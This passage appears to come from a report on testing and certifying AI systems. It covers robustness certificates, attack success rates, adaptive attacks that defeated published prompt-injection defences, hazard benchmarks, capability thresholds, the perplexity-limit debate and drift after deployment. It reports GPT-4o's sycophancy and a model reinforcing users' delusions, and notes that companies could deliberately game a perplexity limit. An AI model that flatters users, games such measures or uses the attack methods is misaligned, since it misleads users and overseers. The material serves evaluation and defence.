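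A laboratory has to estimate pA by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives the usual settings as 100,000 noisy copies per image and at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. At these settings, about 90,300 copies must agree before the laboratory can use 0.9 as the lower bound for pA. If the lower bound is 0.5 or less, the method gives no certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is slightly less than four times *s*. The calculation also relies on good random numbers, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) examines what happens when an attacker tampers with the source of those numbers.

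More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Noise level *s* | Accuracy on unchanged images | Radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Later methods do better. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues added a program that removes noise before classification and reported a certified accuracy of 71% at radius 0.5 in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023). In a 2024 study, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. They estimated human accuracy on such pictures at around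 90%.

Certified accuracy works very well as a requirement because a standard can specify the radius, noise level, sample size and test images, and laboratories should then get nearly the same result. But the certificate covers only the slower version of the model, which votes over noisy copies of each input. If the maker sells the faster original, the certificate does not apply to the product sold. The certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified if it is stable.

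### Fog, dirt and rephrased questions

A radius of 0.64 is very small. If an opponent spread the change evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet picture, each value would move by less than half a brightness level out of 255. People would barely notice a thin haze that brightens every value by a tenth of its range, but the certificate doesn't cover it because it is a change of about 39, roughly 60 times the certified radius.

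The system may still work in fog, because the guarantee covers the worst change within the radius, and fog is a particular, fairly harmless kind of change. Its effect needs a separate test. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark (2019) applies 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and motion blur, at five levels of severity. For a forklift or a car, accuracy in simulated fog is more informative than a certified radius, though it is an average rather than a guarantee, and real fog may differ from the simulation.

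The definition becomes doubtful for language, because adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that should reverse the answer, while rewriting the whole sentence may leave its meaning intact. Researchers can certify that an answer stays the same when somebody swaps words for synonyms from a fixed list, but users don't limit themselves to the list. A standard for a chatbot would need sets of questions that people have judged equivalent, like the variants that Kelly and colleagues used, and a limit on how often the answers may differ.

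The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the assessment of neural networks for robustness. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. Part 3 covers statistical methods. The series gives laboratories common procedures, but whoever applies them must choose the range of changes and the pass mark. For the detector, someone who knows warehouses has to decide how much fog, dust or darkness it must tolerate.

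### Security controls and attack success rates

Most security standards are lists of controls. EN 304 223, which the European standards body ETSI announced in early 2026, sets out 13 principles for securing AI models and systems from design to disposal. Developers have to assess threats, restrict access, keep track of their data and models, and test systems before release. Auditors can check each item and will usually agree on whether it has been met.

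EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited it for that purpose. The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is still working on prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard intended to provide that presumption. The standard has to make Article 15 concrete. That article lists threats such as manipulated training data and inputs designed to mislead a model, and requires measures against them "where appropriate", but it sets no particular level of resistance.

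Controls can prevent problems that no test of a chatbot's answers would detect, such as the theft of a model or the use of an unpatched server. But a company can implement every control on the list and still sell a system that obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email.

The obvious measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attacker achieves a defined goal. It is close to what the buyer cares about, but it depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. A rate this low can still leave an agent vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would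 have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In the competition, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

A standard should state the success rate for a given number of attempts, a given goal, and a given level of access to the system. Otherwise, a provider can report the rate for a single attempt.

### An opponent who adapts

Even a well-specified success rate is misleading if the attacks are fixed in advance. Failure-rate calculations assume that test cases resemble the cases the system meets in use. Warehouse workers don't choose their clothes to evade the forklift detector, so testers can draw a representative sample of them. An attacker looks for the cases that the system handles worst, so even a very large sample of past attacks doesn't represent that search.

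This problem is worse because the attacker acts after the developer. The developer can train the system to resist each published attack, but the attacker then studies the finished defence and designs a new attack. If a system blocks 990 of 1,000 possible attacks and the test contains only those 990, the system gets a perfect score, even though an attacker who finds one of the other ten will get in every time.

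This has happened repeatedly in research. Cohen and colleagues noted that stronger attacks had broken many published defences for image classifiers, and gave this as a reason for seeking guarantees. Milad Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

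A better requirement would specify the attacker's resources instead of the attacks. Security evaluators who use the Common Criteria, an international scheme for products such as smart cards, already rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product that it takes. A product passes if it resists attacks below a certain rating. An AI standard could require that three qualified testers with a week and full documentation fail to reach a stated goal. The UK AI Security Institute has reported results in this form. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

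This kind of testing is hard to reproduce because skilled testers are scarce and differ in ability, so one laboratory may break a system that another approves. The result also goes out of date quickly, because an attack that took an expert seven hours takes a few minutes once somebody publishes the method. Even so, knowing how many hours of effort it took to break a system is more useful to a buyer than a perfect score on last year's attacks. A sensible standard for an AI product would require the controls, a fixed set of attacks as a minimum, and then a period of adaptive testing by outsiders.

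### Hazard benchmarks for general-purpose models

Unlike a forklift detector, which has one task, a chatbot gets questions about almost anything, so hazard benchmarks divide harm into categories and send the model many questions in each. The best-known attempt at a common standard is AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024. It covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. The official test uses about 12,000 hidden prompts, and a group of AI graders judges whether each answer violates a written policy.

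The grades depend on the share of a system's answers that are violating. A system is "excellent" if that share is below 0.1%. The other grades compare the share with that of a reference based on small, openly available models. A system is "very good" if its share is less than half the reference's, "good" if it is between half and one and a half times the reference's, and "poor" if it is more than three times the reference's.

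This is a proper requirement under the drafting rules of ISO and IEC. It defines the hazards, prompts, graders and limits, so anyone can tell whether a system passed. But the top grade depends as much on the graders' accuracy as on the chatbot's safety. It allows at most 11 violations in 12,000 answers, so if the graders wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, even a perfect chatbot would miss the grade more than half the time. The relative grades have a different weakness. "Good" means only that a system is about as safe as the reference, and nobody has shown that the reference is safe enough for, say, children.

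A chatbot could also get the top grade by refusing to answer anything, so a useful requirement based on AILuminate would need to limit refusals of harmless questions as well, just as the forklift clause limits false alarms. The main test uses ordinary prompts, so a good grade is evidence of how a chatbot responds to ordinary users but not to determined attackers. When MLCommons added common methods of evading safeguards in a trial version in October 2025, scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

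### Capability thresholds

Some frameworks address what a model could do if it were misused or left unsupervised. A capability threshold specifies an ability dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. Unlike acceptance criteria, these are thresholds the developer hopes the model will not reach. They also differ from hazard benchmarks because a model can have a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use.

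| Threshold | What is measurable | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: the law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations | The number of operations | A close link to danger, since better methods get more ability from the same computing power |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" for biology: the model gives novices meaningful extra help to create known threats | The difference between novices with and without the model, in a controlled trial on safe substitute tasks | A number for "meaningful" |
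| The same framework, "Critical" for self-improvement: AI achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Elapsed time | A definition of "generation" beyond an example, and any warning before it happens |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 version), for AI research: the model can fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work | Performance on selected research tasks | A list of tasks that would count as the whole job |

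The computing threshold is the only one that two assessors could apply independently and expect to agree on, but it is also the least informative about what a model can do. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, instead requires each company that signs it to define its own measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities. This prevents a company from relying on a purely verbal threshold, but two companies can still choose different measures and limits for the same danger.

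Vague thresholds have already caused difficulty. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against help with weapons. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for these safeguards, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. The decision was cautious and sound, but the company was judging its own product, and a competitor with the same test results could have decided the opposite.

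Access to better evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. The published version also omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

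### The proposal to limit perplexity

Perplexity avoids most of these ambiguities. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen; lower perplexity means better predictions. A model's log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of ln 2, or 0.69, and a perplexity of 2. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and before they train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

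Pachocki published figures for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expected important new abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know what they would be. He proposed common limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements", that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI.

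Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their plan would require companies to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

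Log-perplexity is attractive to anyone writing a requirement because it is a simple average that two laboratories can both calculate from the same model and text, with no graders and almost no random variation. It can also be measured on models whose abilities nobody has yet thought to test.

Comparing perplexity between companies takes more care. Davidmanheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, if two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total −ln *p* of 1,000, the one that divides it into 1,300 tokens averages 0.77 per token and the one that uses 1,800 averages 0.56. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment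 was not hard. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also thought, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), that an independent body could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test texts.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, called the measure an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also noted in the post that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to get more out of that later stage.

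Perplexity can miss large differences in capability between models. In Lorica's comparison, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. Judged by a limit on perplexity alone, AI development would have appeared to pause during that time.

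Companies could also game the measure, because a limit gives them a reason to score badly. Larsen and colleagues gave the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite and it stays within any limit. An auditor would notice that, but might not notice a subtler change to the training data. It may also be unclear whether a company is gaming the measure or improving its methods, for example when it trains a model to predict several tokens at once.

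Larsen and colleagues still favoured the proposal. They argued that the gap in coverage makes it incomplete rather than harmful, and that companies could amend the rule when somebody abused it. They worried more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, so progress would jump when the companies lifted it or one of them broke it. Kaplan raised this concern too.

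The disagreement is partly about what the limit should prevent. Kaplan wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, whereas Altman and Brockman want to limit how far its abilities exceed people's. Perplexity measures neither directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These are closer to Kaplan's concern but much harder to measure, as METR found. A score that combines many benchmarks, such as the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, does capture the effect of later training, but it depends on benchmarks that models may have seen or outgrown.

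Perplexity could work as one limit among several, if an independent body held the test texts and could inspect the training. The condition for lifting the limit is harder to write. Pachocki's example of such a condition was the development of a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Nobody has yet specified how well that successor would have to work, who would test it, or what result would count as a pass.

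## How AI systems change after they have been assessed

A failure rate, a certified radius or a perplexity score describes one version of a system on one set of data. People who rely on that result use the system later, when the software, the cases it handles, or both may have changed.

### The tested system and the system in use

Call the tested version f₀, and call the population that the test cases represent D₀. The test showed that f₀ met a threshold on D₀. Some months later, users have a version fₜ and give it cases from a population Dₜ. If M(f, D) is the score of version f on population D, the change since the test is

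M(fₜ, Dₜ) − M(f₀, D₀) = [M(fₜ, Dₜ) − M(f₀, Dₜ)] + [M(f₀, Dₜ) − M(f₀, D₀)]

The left bracket is the effect of the new software on today's cases, and the right bracket is the effect of today's cases on the old software.

A change in an AI system's software or in its users' behaviour can lower its accuracy, even when the other stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 on the same 1,000 questions about prime numbers. The March version got 84.0% right and the June version 51.1%. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a program at the grocery delivery company Instacart that suggested replacements for sold-out products. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed people's shopping habits.

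A provider that repeats the original test after every update measures M(fₜ, D₀), which should reveal whether the software has become worse at the old cases. This test would have missed Instacart's problem, because the program presumably still did well on the previous year's orders.

In these formulas, f has to stand for everything that shapes the output, including the trained model and the instructions, settings and tools around it.

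### Five kinds of change

| Change | Who causes it | Who can see it | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning during use | Users, through a learning process that the provider switched on | The provider, if it records each step | Continuously |
| Scheduled retraining | The provider | The provider, and customers if it tells them | At each release, often weeks or months apart |
| Update of an underlying model | The company that supplies the model | The supplier, and sometimes the provider | Overnight, at a time the supplier chooses |
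| New prompts (standing instructions), memory, tools or documents | The provider, its customers, individual users and the owners of outside sources | Each of them sees mainly their own changes | Immediately |
| Drift in the world | Applicants, patients, markets or the weather | Nobody, until somebody compares the outputs with correct answers | Over years or within days |

The program that ranks job applications could go through all five changes in one year. The provider could retrain it, a new language model could replace the one it uses, and applicants could start writing their CVs with chatbots. Its rankings could also adjust whenever a recruiter rejects a suggestion, and an employer could add a new pay policy to the documents it consults. The provider plans the retraining and can test the result before release, but may learn about the new language model only when a customer complains.

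Changes also differ in where they occur. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish three places: the model itself; the system around it, such as its instructions, filters and tools; and the surface through which people use it, such as a chatbot or an API (an interface through which other programs use the model). They point out that governance rules focus on the model, although many changes happen in the system around it.

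### A frozen model that stops meeting its requirement

Suppose a program checks scans for a disease. It raises an alarm for 90% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of people without it (its specificity). A standard requires at least 60% of its alarms to be correct. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients before and after the disease becomes rarer.

| | 10% of patients are ill | 2% of patients are ill |
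|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 27% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |

The program first meets the requirement and then fails it, although nobody has changed the code. It falls below the 60% limit when fewer than about 7.7% of patients are ill. A hospital could cause this by scanning everybody instead of only the patients a doctor referred. Accuracy rises slightly, so a provider that tracked only accuracy would think the program had improved. To meet the 60% limit again with the same sensitivity, the program would have to raise no more than 12 false alarms per 1,000 patients instead of 49, which means a specificity of 98.8%.

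A committee could avoid the problem by setting limits for sensitivity and specificity instead, as the forklift clause does for its two rates, and the program would still conform. But a radiologist who finds that nearly three in four alarms are false may start to ignore them, so a more stable requirement isn't necessarily more useful. The committee could also specify the range of prevalence (the share of patients who are ill) for which the verdict holds. Even sensitivity stays the same only if the ill patients resemble those in the test. A hospital that starts scanning everybody will probably see more early cases, which may be harder to detect.

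Only the mix of patients changed in this example, but drift can also change the right answer for a given case. A house worth $400,000 in spring may be worth less in autumn, even if the house itself is unchanged. Brecker and colleagues attribute a $304 million loss at the property company Zillow to this kind of drift. Zillow had not adjusted its algorithm to the market, so the algorithm overestimated the value of the houses the company bought. Zillow closed its house-buying business in November 2021. The figure probably overstates the effect of drift alone, since the loss also depended on how many houses managers chose to buy based on the estimates.

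Their study also contains a much less detailed medical case. A data scientist described a system that used measurements of people's steps to detect certain illnesses. It did well in testing, but once in use it could not handle a patient whose rare illness affected walking in a different way. The developers at first suspected a fault in the device that sent the data. This is one person's account, without figures. The weakness already existed when the system was tested, but D₀ included no such patient.

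### New models under familiar names

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a range of tasks. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion survey questions in March but only 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5's accuracy on prime number questions rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Random variation can't explain differences this large. When they ran each version of GPT-3.5 on the survey twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's, while 27% of answers differed between the two versions.

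The differences are harder to interpret. The first version of the paper tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, described a further test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite". The apparent collapse in mathematical ability was therefore largely a change in which answer the model guessed.

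In the revised paper, half the numbers are composite. The June model classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite, so it scored about 50%. The March model still did much better than guessing, perhaps because the composites were easier. Chen and colleagues drew them at random, so many were even or ended in five, whereas the newsletter's test had excluded numbers with factors below 30.

The code test had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June model was worse at obeying the instruction to give only code and put formatting marks around it. With the extra text removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%, so GPT-4 had become better at programming.

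The newsletter concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost abilities. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it matters less for conformity assessment, because a requirement concerns what a product does. A customer whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have had a broken product in June. The newsletter made the same point about products built on these models.

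Testing an update before release doesn't always prevent such problems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's automated tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing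 it three days later.

An outside assessor with the same tests and thresholds would probably have approved the update too. Reassessment detects changes only in the qualities it measures, and OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle.

Later in 2025, another OpenAI model changed in the opposite direction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared August and October results for the model that OpenAI's API offered as "gpt-5-chat-latest". Another AI model played a user with conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudo-scientific ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. In August, bad behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion was about ten times as common as good behaviour such as pushing back. In October, good behaviour was more common by a similar margin.

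Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and a different team ran the August tests. But GPT-4o, which the teams tested at the same two times, hardly changed, so a difference in the test method is an unlikely explanation.

### Changes around the model

A provider can also alter a product considerably without retraining its model. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code complained that it had become worse. There were three causes:

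- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long waits. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The company reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug in how the tool stored data for reuse, which it fixed on 10 April.
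- On 16 April, it added an instruction to be less wordy. Anthropic found that this reduced the quality of the code when combined with other changes to the prompt, and removed it on 20 April.

Customers who used the models through the API were not affected, so the model and the product built on it had separate histories.

Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its own tests. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public, that the bug appeared only in stale sessions, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. To detect a fall from 80% to 77%, for example, four times out of five with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester would need about 2,900 questions for each version, or fewer if both versions answered the same questions. User complaints are also an imprecise signal. When three infrastructure bugs affected Claude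 in August 2025, Anthropic had difficulty telling the first reports from normal variation, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The amount of reasoning a model does can affect safety as well as quality. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford (2026; not Jared Kaplan of Anthropic) trained a small open model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice alone, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A safety test with reasoning on would therefore have missed a problem that appeared when an operator turned reasoning off to save money. Kaplan caused the change deliberately and saw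 this effect in one small model, so it may not occur in larger commercial ones. The experiment is still a good reason to record the reasoning setting as part of f₀.

A model can also behave differently depending on the service through which people use it. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much bad behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the ChatGPT app, while for GPT-5 the app was somewhat worse. OpenAI offered these API models specifically so that people could evaluate the ones in the app. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure by default adds content filters that OpenAI's own API lacks. A result from one service may not apply to another, even when the model has the same name.

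Memory could have the widest effect, because two customers with the same version no longer have quite the same system. There is little evidence so far that this causes harm. OpenAI found that stored information about a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory can reinforce delusions, but couldn't test this because they ran their ChatGPT conversations in temporary chats.

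### Is ordinary version control enough?

Arguably, little of this is special to AI. Companies have updated software for decades, and they use version control to number each version, record what changed and keep the old versions. If most AI systems do not change between releases, an assessor can assess one release and a customer can keep using it until somebody has assessed the next.

Much of the evidence about changing software fits this view. Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had labelled with different dates, so a customer who stayed with the March version would not have experienced the change. Kirgis and colleagues tested a model with "latest" in its name, which suggests that OpenAI might replace the model behind that name. Anthropic could date and reverse its three changes to Claude Code, and OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o.

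Systems that learn during use also seem to be uncommon. Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 experts, who reported that most AI systems can't learn continuously, so people have to feed in new data. Many organisations avoid even that, for fear of making the system worse. But the interviews ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, so they may not describe today's agents well.

Fixed versions can be quite stable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hourly requests to 189 model services at ten companies for more than four months and looked for sudden shifts in the probabilities used to generate the answers. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. None was at OpenAI, where they followed 19 services for a combined 6.9 years. By the reasoning of the zero-failure test, that result is still compatible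 with a rate as high as one change per service every 2.3 years.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights (the numbers set by training) are public. A customer who needs stability could download such a model and run a fixed copy. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether the answers became worse. None of the companies that Chauvin and colleagues asked gave details, though one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

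Customers depend on the supplier for version control, which weakens the argument based on it. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models. All nine used versioned names, but only five documented a way to stay on a fixed version. None let outsiders check whether the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. One person made these ratings and a co-author then checked them, but most concern simple facts about public documents.

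The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a fingerprint computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so an assessor can confirm later that nothing has changed. Other suppliers could do the same, and buyers could insist on it. But suppliers can still withdraw a fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall note, for example, that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, so providers whose products used it through that API had to change models.

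Version control is also less helpful for an agent that stores memories or reads live websites. A provider could save a copy of the model, prompt and tools, but it would also need to record each user's memory and every page the agent read. It can do this to investigate one incident, but an assessor cannot test every combination of memories and pages in advance. The assessor has to test a sample and assume that the rest are similar.

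Version control can't prevent drift caused by changes in the world. Zillow and Instacart got into trouble because their systems stayed the same while their customers and markets changed. Brecker and colleagues object that regulators and assessors often accept static systems and reject those that learn, although a static system can also stop meeting its requirements. They are right about the inconsistency, but a system that learns in use can pick up new mistakes between tests.

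Version control would have prevented or shortened most of the software problems described here, and it is reasonable to require it before anything more elaborate. But providers usually fix drift by retraining the model, as Instacart's case suggests. The company quickly had to adjust how it trained its models. Retraining creates a new version that nobody has assessed, but a provider that freezes its system to preserve a test result gives up the main way of keeping it accurate.

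## Rules that decide which changes need a new assessment

Reassessing a system after its provider retrains it takes time and money, so the law has to specify when reassessment is necessary. A regulator can choose from four basic rules, each of which leads to a different kind of mistake.

| Rule | What happens when a provider retrains its system | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid changes | The provider may not sell the new version | Systems go out of date and known faults stay in use |
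| Reassess every change | The provider waits for a new verdict | Repairs arrive late, or providers stop making them |
| Reassess only significant changes | Somebody first decides whether the change matters | A change that looked minor does harm |
| Approve a range of changes in advance | The provider releases the version if it is within the range and passes the agreed tests | The range is too wide, or permitted changes add up |

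Software changes too fast for a regulator to reassess every version. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k), the application used for most AI devices, within 90 days, not counting the time the maker takes to answer questions. The ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" came about 58 days apart on average. At that pace, the next version would usually be ready before the FDA decided on the previous one.

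A rule that requires reassessment only after significant changes depends on someone recognising which changes are significant. OpenAI expected the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic to be fairly subtle, so it would probably have classed the update as minor under such a rule.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argued in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* that the central risks are missed by the distinction between adaptive algorithms and "locked" ones, which always give the same output for the same input. Approving only locked algorithms may therefore be less cautious than it looks. For example, the scanning program was locked, and its alarms still became mostly wrong when the disease became rarer.

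Babic and colleagues were right that locking an algorithm does not stop drift, but they did not argue for letting algorithms adapt freely. Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, a republished press release, quotes their warning that "subtle, often unrecognized parametric updates" can also cause costly mistakes. They proposed that regulators and makers monitor systems together and continuously, but a regulator would still have to decide what a maker may change.

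### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act combines the last two rules in the table. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system reaches the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose it was assessed for. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user.

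A change of purpose is usually easy to recognise, as when an employer's program for ranking applicants starts recommending whom to dismiss. It is much harder to tell whether a change affects compliance. Nobody can say whether a fall in accuracy from 93% to 91% matters when the only standard is the word "appropriate". The definition also leaves open whether a change that improves accuracy "affects" compliance.

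Whether a change needs a new assessment depends partly on who decides. For systems assessed under Annex VII, the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider decides and also carries out any new assessment.

Providers can avoid a new assessment for some changes by planning them in advance. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them, and their effect on performance, at the initial assessment. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe these changes in detail, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. Manual retraining can also be exempt, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes any change the provider planned in the initial assessment.

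*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. A provider could write "we will retrain the program on new CVs", which would exempt almost any change. Or the provider could commit to retraining every quarter on at least 20,000 CVs, keeping the same inputs, and releasing a version only if its results match an expert panel's in 90% of cases and that rate falls by no more than two points for any group. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and the most useful thing it could settle in them is the level of detail required. Substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law, so the maker of a scanning program may have to judge the same update by two different tests.

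*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes a workflow shared by the American and European systems, in which manufacturers submit a plan for changes and then follow it. This is true of medical devices that a notified body assesses, but the provider of a hiring program has nobody to submit its plan to and approves the plan itself.

Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring program that learns from recruiters' decisions might start by ranking career changers too low. Recruiters would rarely read those applications, so they would rarely hire career changers, and the program would learn from those decisions to keep ranking them low. Ordinary accuracy tests may not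 reveal the problem, because the program's rankings would agree with the recruiters' decisions.

A standard could make the duty testable by requiring the provider to show recruiters a random 2% of low-ranked applications without the rankings, and to compare the recruiters' judgments with the program's rankings. The same loop arises more slowly when the provider retrains the program by hand on last year's hiring decisions. The duty less clearly applies in that case, because the Act's preamble describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting".

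### How the FDA came to approve changes in advance

In the United States, a maker generally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That rule suited devices that changed rarely. In April 2019, the FDA suggested in a discussion paper on AI software that a maker could instead describe future changes in its first application. It called the list of changes "pre-specifications" and the method for making them an "algorithm change protocol".

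Congress gave the idea a legal basis on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under it, a maker does not need a new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. The FDA may require the maker to update the labelling, notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan, and meet performance requirements for each change.

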